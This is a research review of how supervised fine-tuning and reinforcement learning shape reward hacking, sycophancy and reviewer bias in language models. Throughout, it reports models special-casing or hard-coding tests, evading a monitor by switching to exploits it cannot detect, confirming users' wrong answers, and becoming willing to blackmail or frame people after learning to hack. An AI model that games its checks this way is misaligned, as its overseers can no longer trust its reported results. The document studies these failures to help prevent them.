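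$$P(\text{exploit}) = P(\text{reasons about passing}) \times P(\text{exploit} \mid \text{reasons about passing})$$

Training on the honest examples lowers the second factor, because the reasoning always ends in an honest program. But it can raise the first factor, if the examples contain more of this reasoning than the model would normally write. With made-up numbers for the second factor and for each model's starting point:

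| Starting model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely thinks about passing the tests | 10% × 50% = 5% | 32% × 30% = 9.6% |
| Usually thinks about passing the tests | 80% × 50% = 40% | 32% × 30% = 9.6% |

The same examples nearly double one model's exploits and cut the other's by three-quarters. This matches the pattern across OpenAI's models, where hacking rose if it started low and fell if it started high.

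A perfect imitator would have a second factor of zero, since no example ends in an exploit. The increase therefore depends on the model learning to reason about the tests faster than it learns what to do afterwards, which is plausible with only 146 examples. One reader suggested that a model has weaker habits about how to reason than about which answers to give, so training changes its reasoning first and its answers follow. Another expected that much longer training on the same examples would bring hacking below its starting rate. This is consistent with the formula but is still a prediction.

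Turner had proposed the experiment because he thinks training reinforces whatever computation led to an answer, so training on a right answer reached for the wrong reasons reinforces those reasons too. A commenter objected that the experiment shows only that training reinforces the reasoning a model writes down, which is unsurprising because that text is part of the demonstration. The commenter found it less clear whether training also reinforces the hidden computation, because training favours whichever parameter change most easily makes the same tokens more probable.

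If training on the programs without the reasoning no longer increased hacking, the reasoning would be the likely cause. Several readers proposed this experiment, and Azarbal agreed that it would be very informative.

Jose and Stastny (2026) provide some indirect support in *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as acceptable, for instance because it helps developers find and fix flaws in their tests. These were articles about hacking rather than worked examples of it. During later reinforcement learning on coding problems with faulty tests, the model learned to hack faster and more reliably than the original model, with nearly every run hacking after 10 to 15 steps. The experiment shows that text about exploits can make a model more ready to use them, but because the documents both described the exploits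 and approved of them, it can't separate the effects of knowledge and approval.

### Traces that no reviewer could see

Removing suspicious reasoning would not help if the programs themselves carried a trace of the model's disposition. Cloud and colleagues (2025) use the term "subliminal learning" for cases where a student model picks up a trait from a teacher's outputs although nothing in them appears to express it. In the coding task, a teacher inclined to special-case tests might write a genuine `is_prime` whose spacing or variable names differ very slightly from those in a program by a model without that inclination. A student trained on such programs could pick up the inclination along with these small differences.

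A short calculation makes this less mysterious. Suppose that the teacher and the student start from the same parameters $\theta_0$, and that further training has moved the teacher to $\theta_0 + \delta$. Let $J$ be the matrix that gives the effect of each parameter on the model's numerical outputs for some prompt. For small changes, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by $J\delta$. A training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's changes the student's parameters by a positive multiple of $J^\top J\delta$. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

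$$\delta \cdot J^\top J\,\delta = \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The step never points away from the teacher, whatever the prompt. Copying the teacher's answers to harmless questions can therefore move the student towards all of the teacher's dispositions, including ones those questions never bring out. This result depends on the student and teacher sharing a starting point. If the student started elsewhere, its parameters would mean something different, and copying the teacher's outputs would not be expected to recreate the teacher's change. The calculation also assumes that the student matches the teacher's full probabilities, whereas SFT on sampled text gives a noisier signal.

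Subliminal transfer depends on the teacher and student sharing a starting point, so Azarbal and colleagues tested for it by training other models on GPT-4o-mini's solutions. Hacking also rose in GPT-4o, so they conclude that the effect is not purely subliminal. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, however, so subliminal transfer may have contributed there. It could also have contributed in GPT-4o if the two models share an ancestor. The "teacher" in this experiment was GPT-4o-mini under a different prompt, so the calculation applies only to the extent that a prompt works like a small change to the parameters.

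Africa and Mani trained models to misbehave so they could study the effects of later training. They considered including subliminal learning among the failures but dropped it because they couldn't produce it reliably across models and datasets. Another of their results fits the idea that transfer is easier between related models. They replaced some of the training answers for an 8-billion-parameter model that hacked its rewards. Answers from the well-behaved version of the same model reduced its hacking further, while answers from a stronger 70-billion-parameter model made the improvement smaller. They didn't test whether shared parameters were the reason, and differences in style or difficulty could have the same effect.

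On this evidence, hidden traces may be part of the explanation in the coding experiment, but probably not the main part. They would matter more if developers removed the reasoning or if the reasoning didn't mention the tests, because developers would then have nothing visible to filter.

### Reversing the prompts

If training on honest answers written under an instruction to cheat can make a model worse, the opposite arrangement might make it better. The same group tested this and called it recontextualization. The model writes answers under a prompt that is neutral or discourages an exploit, and SFT then trains it on those answers under a prompt that permits or encourages the exploit.

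In one experiment, users gave GPT-4.1-mini a task and described how they would grade the answer, for example by its length or by certain keywords. The model wrote 50 answers to each request, a judge picked the one that scored best on this flawed measure, and the model was then trained on it with SFT. When the model wrote and trained under the same prompt, it learned to game the measure more, whether the prompt was neutral, encouraged gaming or discouraged it. When it wrote under a neutral prompt and trained under one that told it to overfit to the grading criteria, it gamed the measure less than before training.

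The table sets these results beside those for the honest programs:

| Prompt when the model wrote | Prompt in training | Were there exploits among the examples? | Exploits afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraged exploits | Neutral | No | More in GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, fewer in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini |
| Encouraged exploits | Encouraged exploits | No | Fewer in GPT-4o-mini |
| Neutral | Neutral | Yes, the judge favoured them | More in GPT-4.1-mini |
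| Neutral | Encouraged exploits | Yes, the judge favoured them | Fewer in GPT-4.1-mini |

The effect sizes aren't comparable because the tasks differ, but training on examples without exploits increased hacking in two models, and training on examples selected for exploits reduced it in another. A reviewer could not have predicted either result from the examples without also knowing both prompts.

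One possible explanation is that what an example teaches depends on the prompt it follows. An exploit after a request to cheat teaches the model to follow instructions, which it mostly does already, so it has little to learn. An answer that is more honest than the prompt demanded teaches restraint. The harmful arrangement teaches the opposite of restraint, because it puts reasoning about cheating after a prompt that gave no reason for it.

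Recontextualization also worked over three rounds of rejection-sampling fine-tuning. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained with a reward for both quality and flattery. Its answers were similar in quality to those from ordinary training but contained less flattery. In a coding experiment where one of three visible tests was always wrong, the best results came from having the model write solutions under a prompt that forbade hard-coding the tests, then training it on those solutions under a prompt that told it to do anything to pass them.

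Training a model on honest answers to dishonest requests may teach it to ignore instructions, and the researchers found small declines in how well it followed them. The benefit could also fade in long training runs if behaviour under the two prompts becomes the same. Recontextualization helps only when the acceptance rule or reward is flawed. In a reinforcement learning experiment with a detector that caught 95% of lies, ordinary training reduced the rate of deception from 11.2% to 4.4%, while recontextualization reduced it only to 6.0%.

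*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a related technique for fixed sets of demonstrations that contain exploits. Developers add a request for the exploit to each training prompt, and the model is then less likely to produce it when prompted normally. Jose and Stastny used a similar prompt in reinforcement learning. Their model still learned to hack, but it misbehaved in unrelated ways only when trained without the prompt. They cite a replication by another group that found no measurable benefit, so the technique's effect may depend on the model or the prompt's wording.

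### Situations that the clean examples leave out

In the experiments with prompts, something in the examples pointed towards cheating. But a model can learn the wrong rule even when nothing is wrong with the reasoning or the answers in its examples.

Africa and Mani give a simple case, which follows earlier work by Azarbal and others. A user proposes the greatest common divisor of two numbers and asks whether it is right. In every training example the user is right, and the demonstrated answer confirms it. At test time the user is wrong, for instance suggesting 8 for 48 and 18 when the correct answer is 6. Many of the trained models confirm the wrong answer.

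Every confirmation in the training set was true, so no filter could have caught this. The examples fit the rules "check the answer and report the result" and "agree with the user" equally well, just as coding tasks with sound tests fit both of the programmer's possible goals. Agreeing also takes less work than calculating a divisor.

The experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often, because Africa and Mani wanted models that misbehaved and excluded training runs that failed to produce the misbehaviour. The setup is fairly natural, since a developer who collected only successful tutoring sessions could easily build such a dataset by accident.

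In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested clean examples on much longer tasks. They took runs in which leading models worked on software tasks at the command line. A language model classified half of these runs as exploiting the grading script. The researchers then trained Qwen3-32B on different versions of this dataset and tested the resulting models on 99 new tasks with flawed grading, allowing up to 64 turns per task.

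One version removed every run with an exploit. This is called oracle filtering because no real developer would have perfect labels. Under ordinary prompts, the resulting model hacked on fewer than about 5% of tasks. Another version removed only a fifth of the exploits, leaving them in 44% of the remaining runs. Only that model and the one trained on all the runs exceeded about 5% under ordinary prompts. Removing the exploits therefore worked as intended when the prompt didn't ask for one.

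The researchers then added a prompt that told the model to subvert the intended solution. With this prompt, the model trained on clean runs hacked on roughly 30% of tasks, about the same as Qwen3-32B with no extra training. The clean examples had made the model neither more nor less likely to hack, and the lack of an increase is consistent with the strong form of the claim. With 99 tasks and one training run, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points in each direction, so a modest change could have gone undetected.

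The most likely reason is that none of the clean runs showed the model what to do when asked to cheat. A model that hacks when told to may be following its user's instructions, and Ward and colleagues note that developers might not want it to refuse. The test is still useful for measuring how easily the behaviour comes back.

Their own method reduced the rate under the same prompt to zero, and the model produced as many correct solutions as the one trained on clean runs. The method trains on exploits instead of discarding them. They add two sets of new parameters to the model. Runs that a reviewer has flagged as exploits update only the first set, and almost all the other runs update both. After training they delete the first set, which removes much of what the model learned about exploiting. Only a fifth of the exploits in the data were flagged, so a filter with the same information would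 have left the other four-fifths in the training data.

### Models trained on their own unfiltered answers

In their main study, Africa and Mani train a model that already misbehaves on answers it wrote itself. Because they didn't remove the bad answers, the study helps show how much of the improvement in other experiments comes from filtering, though it doesn't test training on clean examples.

They fine-tuned 108 models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to each show one of four failures. For reward hacking, they used examples in the style of *School of Reward Hacks*. They then applied seven methods that train a model to be consistent with itself. Some of these select among the model's own answers, and one has the model revise a draft. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) takes the model's answer to an ordinary prompt and trains the model to give the same answer when the prompt contains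 a cue that usually triggers the failure.

| Failure | Runs in which it became less common, all methods | Average change with BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −48.5 points |
| Harmful behaviour unrelated to the original fine-tuning | 72% | −17.5 points |
| Reliance on a misleading cue in restaurant reviews | 50% | −13.2 points |
| Sycophancy (confirming users' wrong answers) | 25% | +10.0 points |

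A method with no systematic effect would score about 50% in the first column. By that baseline, reward hacking mostly declined and sycophancy mostly grew. The results varied a lot between runs, so the researchers emphasise the direction of change over its size.

Selection explains little of the decline in hacking. In a control without selection, the model trained on a single answer to each prompt, and hacking still fell in 70% of runs, by 7.1 points on average. This agrees with Proposition 3.2, since the rate of misbehaviour mostly didn't depend on the score. The control left sycophancy almost unchanged (−0.7 points on average), whereas choosing the most confident answer raised it by 4.2 points and self-revision raised it by 7.8.

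Africa and Mani think the two failures differ in how stable they are. Their sycophantic models nearly always used the same template of agreement and praise, so an answer chosen for consistency was likely to be sycophantic. Hacking took many forms, from repeating a question to guessing at test cases, and no single form dominated. As a rough measure, the KL divergence between the answers of a small and a large model was about ten times as large on the hacking prompts as on the sycophancy prompts.

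Almost any further training might have caused part of the decline, because the researchers had recently trained these models to hack on artificial tasks and the habit might not have lasted. GPT-4.1 also hacked less after training on honest programs, and it too started from a high rate. Neither result shows what would happen to a model that rarely hacks, whose rate has little room to fall and more room to rise.

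The BCT results resemble those for recontextualization, since both methods take an answer from a safer prompt and attach it to a riskier one. This approach fails when the answers to the safer prompt already contain the misbehaviour, as they did for the sycophantic models, which agreed with users too readily even under ordinary prompts.

Two further results limit how far the pattern extends. In models that had already gone through RLHF, consistency training changed sycophancy by only −0.2 points, compared with +19.8 points in models that hadn't. And in the 70-billion-parameter models, which the researchers trained only once per condition, the methods increased reward hacking. The researchers call this second result exploratory, but it is a reason to doubt that the methods will always reduce hacking.

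### Filters with a blind spot

Outside an experiment, a filter misses some exploits, and if the model keeps producing new attempts, training can shift it towards those.

Ward and colleagues show this with a very small model in six simple environments. In one, the model answers questions such as the colour of a banana and earns extra reward for adding a word like "actually", "exactly" or "indeed". The monitor detects the first two but not "indeed". When training penalised the flagged answers, the model learned to write "indeed" every time. Across the six environments, discarding flagged attempts had much the same effect as penalising them. The models stopped using the exploits the monitor could detect and used the others almost exclusively, so a developer relying on the monitor would have seen no reward hacking.

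They chose environments where they knew this would happen and didn't measure how common it is in practice. Their monitors were also simple rules, and language model monitors might have less predictable blind spots.

Correcting the tests removes the need to recognise exploits. Jose and Stastny used reinforcement learning to train the same Llama model on two versions of their coding environment, one where it could pass by quitting before the tests ran or by hard-coding the expected outputs, and one where they had closed these loopholes. In most runs on the first version, the model learned to hack and became more willing to blackmail or frame people in unrelated scenarios. This reproduces an earlier finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), whose training also rewarded exploits. The model showed less of this misbehaviour in runs on the repaired version, even though it was still trained to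 maximise a score.

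## Evidence on who demonstrates, what is accepted and how examples conflict

Developers can fix a faulty unit test, but no such test exists for most advice, essays and explanations, so a person or another model has to decide which answers to accept. These reviewers may favour a confident tone or a tidy layout regardless of the content. Different people may also write opposite answers to the same prompt, and SFT then trains the model on both.

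### What reviewers favour

Most of the evidence comes from people choosing the better of two answers, which is close to what reviewers do in rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The evidence is less direct for demonstrations that people write themselves. Patel (2025) explains in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* that picking the best of several answers is much easier than writing a good one.

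Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, searched seven public datasets for preferences without specifying them in advance. They converted both answers in each pair to embeddings and subtracted one from the other. A small network then represented each difference using about four of 32 learned features, and a language model named each feature. They used a regression to estimate how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, with length held constant. They excluded questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding.

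| Source of the comparisons | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14% |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | Gives direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions | +7% |
| Reddit | Is definitive and unqualified | +8% |
| LMArena, a site where users vote between models | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19% |
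| PRISM, a set of conversations about values | Asserts a definite opinion instead of staying neutral | −8% |

People in three of these datasets seem to prefer directness, confidence or polish, but the PRISM result shows that the preference depends on the topic. These results are also only correlations. The uncertainty feature includes deflecting the question, so reviewers may have been penalizing evasion more than honest doubt.

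In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) counted expressions of doubt and certainty in the comparisons used to train a public reward model. Phrases such as "I'm not sure" appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. Reviewers therefore penalised doubt without rewarding claims of certainty, and preferred plain statements with neither. That preference still favours apparent confidence, because people in a separate experiment relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers introduced with "I'm certain".

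Length also seems to have a small effect. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) finds that longer answers in Anthropic's data were only slightly more likely to be chosen. Polish had a larger effect in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), where people reviewed a human's and an AI system's notes on language that demeans disabled people. They agreed with both about equally when judging one sentence at a time, but overall 43.9% preferred the AI system's notes and 23.4% the human's. The study attributes this preference to style and structure.

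A developer who inspects only the accepted answers can't detect every influence on people's choices. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site for comparing models, warns that people may favour a model because it responds faster, though it doesn't measure this effect.

Workload also affects what reviewers accept. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) gave people labels already filled in by an AI system. When they had to correct every label they marked as wrong, they made significantly fewer corrections and left more errors in place. Bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference. A reviewer who must rewrite each rejected demonstration can likewise avoid work by accepting a doubtful one.

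Replacing people with a model can make these biases worse. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers to questions, GPT-4o disagreed with human choices in 419 comparisons. In 248 of them (59%), it picked a long answer where people had preferred a concise one.

### How these preferences reach a trained model

A reward model can turn a slight preference into a strong one. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured this by rewriting answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length, jargon or agreement with the user, and comparing people's choices with those of reward models. On average, the exaggerated features correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) and positively with those of a strong reward model (+0.36).

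The training data partly explain this. When only one of two answers used a list or similar structure, people chose it 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for technical jargon. The structured answers may also have been better in other ways, and a reward model cannot easily separate those qualities from the structure.

Copying the chosen answers would pass on the same preferences in a weaker form. If half of a model's answers use lists and reviewers pick the better of two independent attempts, both attempts will use lists in a quarter of the pairs and exactly one will in half of them. If reviewers choose the list in 65.5% of these mixed pairs, 58% of the accepted answers will use lists. A model that imitated the accepted answers perfectly would use lists at that same rate, whereas one that maximised a reward for lists would use them every time.

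The figures from Zhou and colleagues show a similar contrast. Across the chosen and rejected texts, 4.75% contained expressions of doubt. SFT on the chosen texts alone would reduce this to 4.47%, a fall of about 6%. The reward model trained on these comparisons gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and those expressing doubt −1.86. Taken at face value, that gap means a predicted 99.7% chance that people prefer the plain statement. The test used only the openings of answers, such as "I think it's", so the scores may not carry over to complete answers.

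Zhou and colleagues also compared three GPT-3 models from different stages of training. The base and SFT models expressed doubt more often than certainty, and only the RLHF model expressed certainty more often. This fits the view that copying demonstrations passes on less of the bias. However, only one model family had a separate SFT model to test, and its SFT and RLHF stages may have differed in training data as well as method.

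### Confident errors among the accepted answers

A reviewer who prefers confident answers can improve a dataset's accuracy and still leave it with a worse kind of error. Suppose a model writes 100 answers and reviewers accept them at these rates:

| Answer | Before review | Acceptance rate | Number accepted | Share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 30 | 80% | 24 | 49% |
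| Hedged and right | 30 | 50% | 15 | 31% |
| Confident and wrong | 20 | 40% | 8 | 16% |
| Hedged and wrong | 20 | 10% | 2 | 4% |

Review reduces the share of wrong answers from 40% to 20% (10 of the 49 accepted answers). But eight of those ten errors are in confident answers, compared with half of the errors before review. Confident and hedged answers were equally likely to be wrong before review. Among the accepted answers, 25% of the confident ones are wrong and 12% of the hedged ones, so hedged answers are now more reliable.

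A model that copied this set perfectly would give confident wrong answers 16% of the time, down from 20%. A real model probably can't match that rate on new questions, because tone is much easier to copy than knowledge. If it learns only the tone, it answers confidently 65% of the time and is still wrong 40% of the time, so confident errors rise to 26% of its answers.

Training the model to maximise its acceptance rate would be worse still. If the model can't tell which of its answers are right, reviewers accept 64% of its confident answers and 34% of its hedged ones. It therefore maximises acceptance by always sounding confident, and 40% of its answers are then confident errors. If users act on 90% of confident answers and 10% of hedged ones, roughly as in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, they act on errors in 20% of cases with the original model, 25% with the model that imitates accepted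 answers and 36% with the one that maximises acceptance.

This is reward hacking, because a confident tone makes wrong answers four times as likely to pass a review meant to reject them. As with special-casing, copying a fixed set of demonstrations produces milder reward hacking than repeatedly selecting from the model's own outputs.

Reviewers are often right, though, to prefer a correct answer stated plainly to one buried in qualifications, because readers gain more from it. The problem is that reviewers also accept confident errors. If they checked the facts and accepted only 10% of confident errors, the same rate as for hedged errors, errors would make up 9% of the accepted set and only half of those errors would be confident.

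### Demonstrators who contradict each other

Suppose that every demonstrator writes carefully and no reviewer is biased, but the demonstrators disagree about a borderline request, so 60% of the demonstrations refuse it and 40% comply. The SFT loss is lowest when a model matches the proportions in its examples, so the best imitator also refuses 60% of the time, and two independent samples from it contradict each other with probability $2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 48\%$. The model is inconsistent even if each demonstrator was consistent. A user who wants it to comply can ask again, and at least one of five attempts would succeed 92% of the time.

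SFT can't remove this fault, because a model that always refused would have an infinite loss on the 40% of examples that don't refuse. The fault isn't reward hacking, though, since neither answer exploits a check.

Developers could have the model choose its most probable token at each step instead of sampling. That makes its answers nearly repeatable but doesn't guarantee that they follow the majority. If refusals have a total probability of 60%, and half begin with "Sorry" and half with "I can't", each opening has a probability of 30%. If every compliant answer begins with "Sure", that word has a probability of 40%, so the model always complies.

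Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often finished models respond inconsistently to the same harmful request. He gave 876 requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and collected 20 answers per request from each model, using five random seeds at each of four levels of randomness. Another model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. For 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model tested, the 20 answers did not all get the same label.

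For one request for harmful instructions, the 20 answers were three refusals, nine partial answers and eight full ones. Two of these answers picked at random would have different labels 65% of the time. Requests for copyrighted text were the least stable category, with the most common label covering 57% of the answers on average, close to the 60% in the example above.

Larsen didn't trace the contradictions to conflicting demonstrations, and the study tested finished models whose training went beyond SFT. Some of the changes had other causes. Even with the randomness setting at zero, labels changed for 5% to 12% of requests, which Larsen attributes to small variations in the computation and inconsistent labelling. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figure rose to 23.6% at the highest setting.

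There is better evidence that the people who provide training data disagree. In the datasets that Movva and colleagues studied, Anthropic's reviewers marked an answer down by 14% if it engaged with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing. LMArena users marked refusals down by 31%, often in favour of toxic content. The two groups saw different prompts, and some refusals on LMArena were probably unnecessary, so the groups might agree more if they judged the same requests. A developer who mixes the datasets still trains the model on both patterns. Reddit users also favoured slang and informality, which reviewers in two other datasets disliked.

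People who write text for training have stable habits. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) builds profiles of people who explained in writing how a statement relates to a passage. One person often chose "Neutral" even when the passage suggested a stronger answer. Meta noticed similar variation among the people who wrote demonstrations for Llama 2. A model trained to imitate all their demonstrations would learn from both careful and careless writers.

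### What a reward model's average hides

Training against a reward model pushes the policy toward the majority view on refusals instead of reproducing the disagreement. If 60% of comparisons favour refusing, the standard loss is lowest when refusing scores $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ above complying. Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty then makes the policy refuse every time. With a penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, starting from the imitator that refuses 60% of the time, the policy refuses about 99% of the time, and two sampled responses differ on whether to refuse only about 2% of the time.

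This depends on the assumption that one function can describe what people want. Chaudhari and colleagues list it among the assumptions behind RLHF, and add that the people who evaluate the finished model may not be those whose judgements trained the reward model.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what the reward model learns when the assumption fails. They call anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input hidden context. It could be the reviewer's identity, income or instructions. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of possible answers. The Borda count of an answer, named after a voting rule, is the average probability that people prefer it to the others:

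$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \text{ preferred to } b)$$

An answer counts as preferred to itself with probability one half, which doesn't affect the ranking. Their Theorem 3.1 states that the learned reward $\hat{u}$ ranks answers in exactly this order:

$$\hat{u}(a) > \hat{u}(b) \iff BC(a) > BC(b)$$

The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model flexible enough to give each answer any score.

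The ranking can differ from a majority vote. Suppose a model can refuse, comply with a warning or comply without one. 60% of reviewers rank the options in that order. The other 40% prefer complying with a warning, then complying without one, then refusing. The table shows how often reviewers prefer the answer in each row to the answer in each column:

| Answer | Refuse | Comply with a warning | Comply without one | Average against the other two |
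|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Comply with a warning | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Comply without one | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model scores complying with a warning highest, although 60% of the reviewers would rather refuse. Refusing would have scored highest if developers had left the third option out of the comparisons, so the outcome depends on which options they include.

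Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that reviewers can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% falsely claimed to prefer complying without a warning over complying with one, the warned answer's average would drop from 70% to 40%, and refusing would win.

Comparisons also record which answer people prefer but not how much it matters to them. In a hypothetical example from the same paper, a company trains an assistant to advise American students on university admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose they are 80% of customers and each loses 1 point of benefit from reading about it, while each low-income student gains 20. Mentioning the grant then adds $0.8 \times (-1) + 0.2 \times 20 = 3.2$ points of benefit on average, but it wins only 20% of comparisons, so the trained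 assistant stops mentioning it.

A model that purely imitated these customers' preferred answers would do only a little better. It would mention the grant 20% of the time, whoever was asking, so four out of five low-income students still wouldn't hear about it. Keeping the minority's view in the mixture helps only if the model applies it to the right users.

Averaging is harmless in some cases. The paper proves that the reward model generally ranks answers by their average benefit if people share the same underlying preferences and differ only by random noise that is alike for every answer. But no method can guarantee this ranking in every case from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

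Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect on Anthropic's data, where some reviewers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They trained reward models on each part and on both together, then had the models score pairs of answers to prompts written to trick a model into doing harm. The jailbreak rate is how often the reward model gave the harmful answer the higher score. Helpfulness accuracy is how often its scores matched people's choices on harmless prompts.

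| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Predicts a range of scores, uses the average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Predicts a range of scores, uses a very low one | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows use the paper's proposed method, which predicts a distribution of scores for each answer. A wide distribution means reviewers with different standards would probably disagree. Scoring each answer by the lowest 1% of its distribution penalises answers that one group would strongly reject. The same model did worse than the standard one when it used the average, so the improvement came entirely from scoring by the lowest 1%. The experiment tested reward models but did not train policies on them.

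### Making the examples consistent

**Written guidelines** give demonstrators and reviewers a shared standard before they start. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends that developers ask for separate ratings of each quality, state which quality matters most and let reviewers answer "unsure". Frequent "unsure" answers could reveal an unclear rule. The paper proposes these mitigations but doesn't report testing them.

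The gap in jailbreak rates between the reward models trained on helpfulness and on harmlessness gives some idea of how much reviewers' instructions can matter. But the two groups of reviewers also judged different conversations, so the instructions may not explain the whole gap. Larsen's models were most stable on requests about self-harm, though that category contained only 15 requests. He thinks this stability is likely because safety training gives clear guidance there.

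**Conditioning on the demonstrator** keeps conflicting demonstrations but labels each with the group that wrote it. In the refusal example, a perfect imitator would then always refuse under one label and always comply under the other, so the 48% contradiction rate would fall to zero within each label. Someone still has to choose which label to use after deployment, so this postpones the decision about the right answer. The method works best where people should get different answers, as with the Pell Grant.

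The labels also have to capture what makes people differ. Movva and colleagues learned separate weights for each reviewer from a few of that person's choices, which improved predictions of the person's other choices. General descriptions of people did less well in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), where adding demographics and experience with AI lowered the prediction score by 0.55 points, and adding people's own ratings of what mattered to them lowered it by 0.23. Developers apparently can't predict much about which answer someone will choose from a stated value such as accuracy.

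**Editing to one standard** reduces disagreement in the data. If editors tried to turn every compliant demonstration into a refusal but missed a tenth of them, 4% of the examples would still comply. Two samples from a perfect imitator would contradict each other about 8% of the time, down from 48% before editing. The quality of the edited data still depends on the chosen standard, and the workload effect in *Bias in the Loop* suggests that editors may leave more than a tenth unchanged.

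Movva and colleagues tried a version of this on comparisons, relabelling LMArena examples in which users had voted against responses that refused harmful requests. This improved safety by 37% on a benchmark for reward models, without reducing overall performance.

Bharadwaj and colleagues corrected reward models' stylistic biases by adding training examples. Where neither answer in a pair had a feature such as jargon, they used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, then trained the reward model on the new pair. On average, the reward models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Vagueness and jargon accounted for most of the improvement, while disagreement over flattery rose from 40.6% to 44.4% because the correction went too far. This remedy can't be applied directly to SFT, which never trains on rejected answers. Developers would have to edit the accepted answers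 or change which ones they accept.

Collections of precedent cases would let demonstrators look up how others had settled similar requests, as courts do. The evidence that this would help is indirect. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, using people's specific feedback on other conversations raised the prediction score by 0.13 points, to 0.36 points above the score from using their ratings of general priorities. The gain is tiny, but it suggests that judgements on particular cases carry information that statements of principle leave out. The study predicted individual choices, so it doesn't show that precedents would bring different demonstrators into agreement.

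## Comparative trials and developers' reports

To test the comparative claim directly, researchers would train one copy of a model by SFT and another by reinforcement learning until both did equally good honest work, then count how often each cheated. Several groups have trained such pairs, but most measured only the quality of the answers. Developers describe reward hacking in their own models more openly, but they rarely have a comparable model trained only on demonstrations.

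### The first pipelines

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) traces the usual sequence of SFT, reward modelling and reinforcement learning to Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation study (2020) and Ouyang and colleagues' InstructGPT (2022).

The final policy in this pipeline has also been through SFT, so comparing it with the SFT model shows what an extra stage and extra human data add. The comparison doesn't show what the same effort would have achieved if the developers had used it to collect more demonstrations. InstructGPT's final model, for example, also benefited from human comparisons that its SFT model was not trained on.

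Reward hacking was already a concern in this early work. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of chat models, credits both projects with observing that a KL penalty helps prevent it.

### Forgetting and performance under new rules

Chu and colleagues (2025) state their main finding in their title, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) reused the earlier paper's card game in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* to follow the effect through training. The model sees four playing cards and has to combine their values into an equation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test on new rules, so a model that has memorised what to do with a king will fail.

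Jin and colleagues trained two models by SFT and then continued with reinforcement learning. Their success rates under the new rules were:

| Point in training | Llama, 11 billion parameters | Qwen, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Best point during SFT | 17.52% | 19.67% |
| End of SFT | 8.97% | 17.09% |
| After reinforcement learning | 15.38% | 19.66% |

Accuracy under the original rules rose throughout SFT while Llama lost half of its ability to adapt, so a developer who tracked only that accuracy would have missed the loss. Reinforcement learning then recovered three-quarters of Llama's loss and nearly all of Qwen's, but it somewhat reduced accuracy under the original rules.

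Neither model did better after reinforcement learning than at its best point during SFT, so the results don't show that reinforcement learning generalises better. Stopping SFT early would have worked at least as well. Jin and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly restored lost abilities. The paper is an unfinished draft with its writers' notes still in the text, which is another reason for caution. Jin and colleagues also didn't measure exploits, and a game with an exact check on each equation offers few.

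Later work has tried to explain why reinforcement learning tends to preserve more of a model's earlier abilities. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld et al., 2025) and other work with connecting the difference to on-policy sampling. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) cites a related finding that forgetting correlates with the KL divergence between the trained model and the base model.

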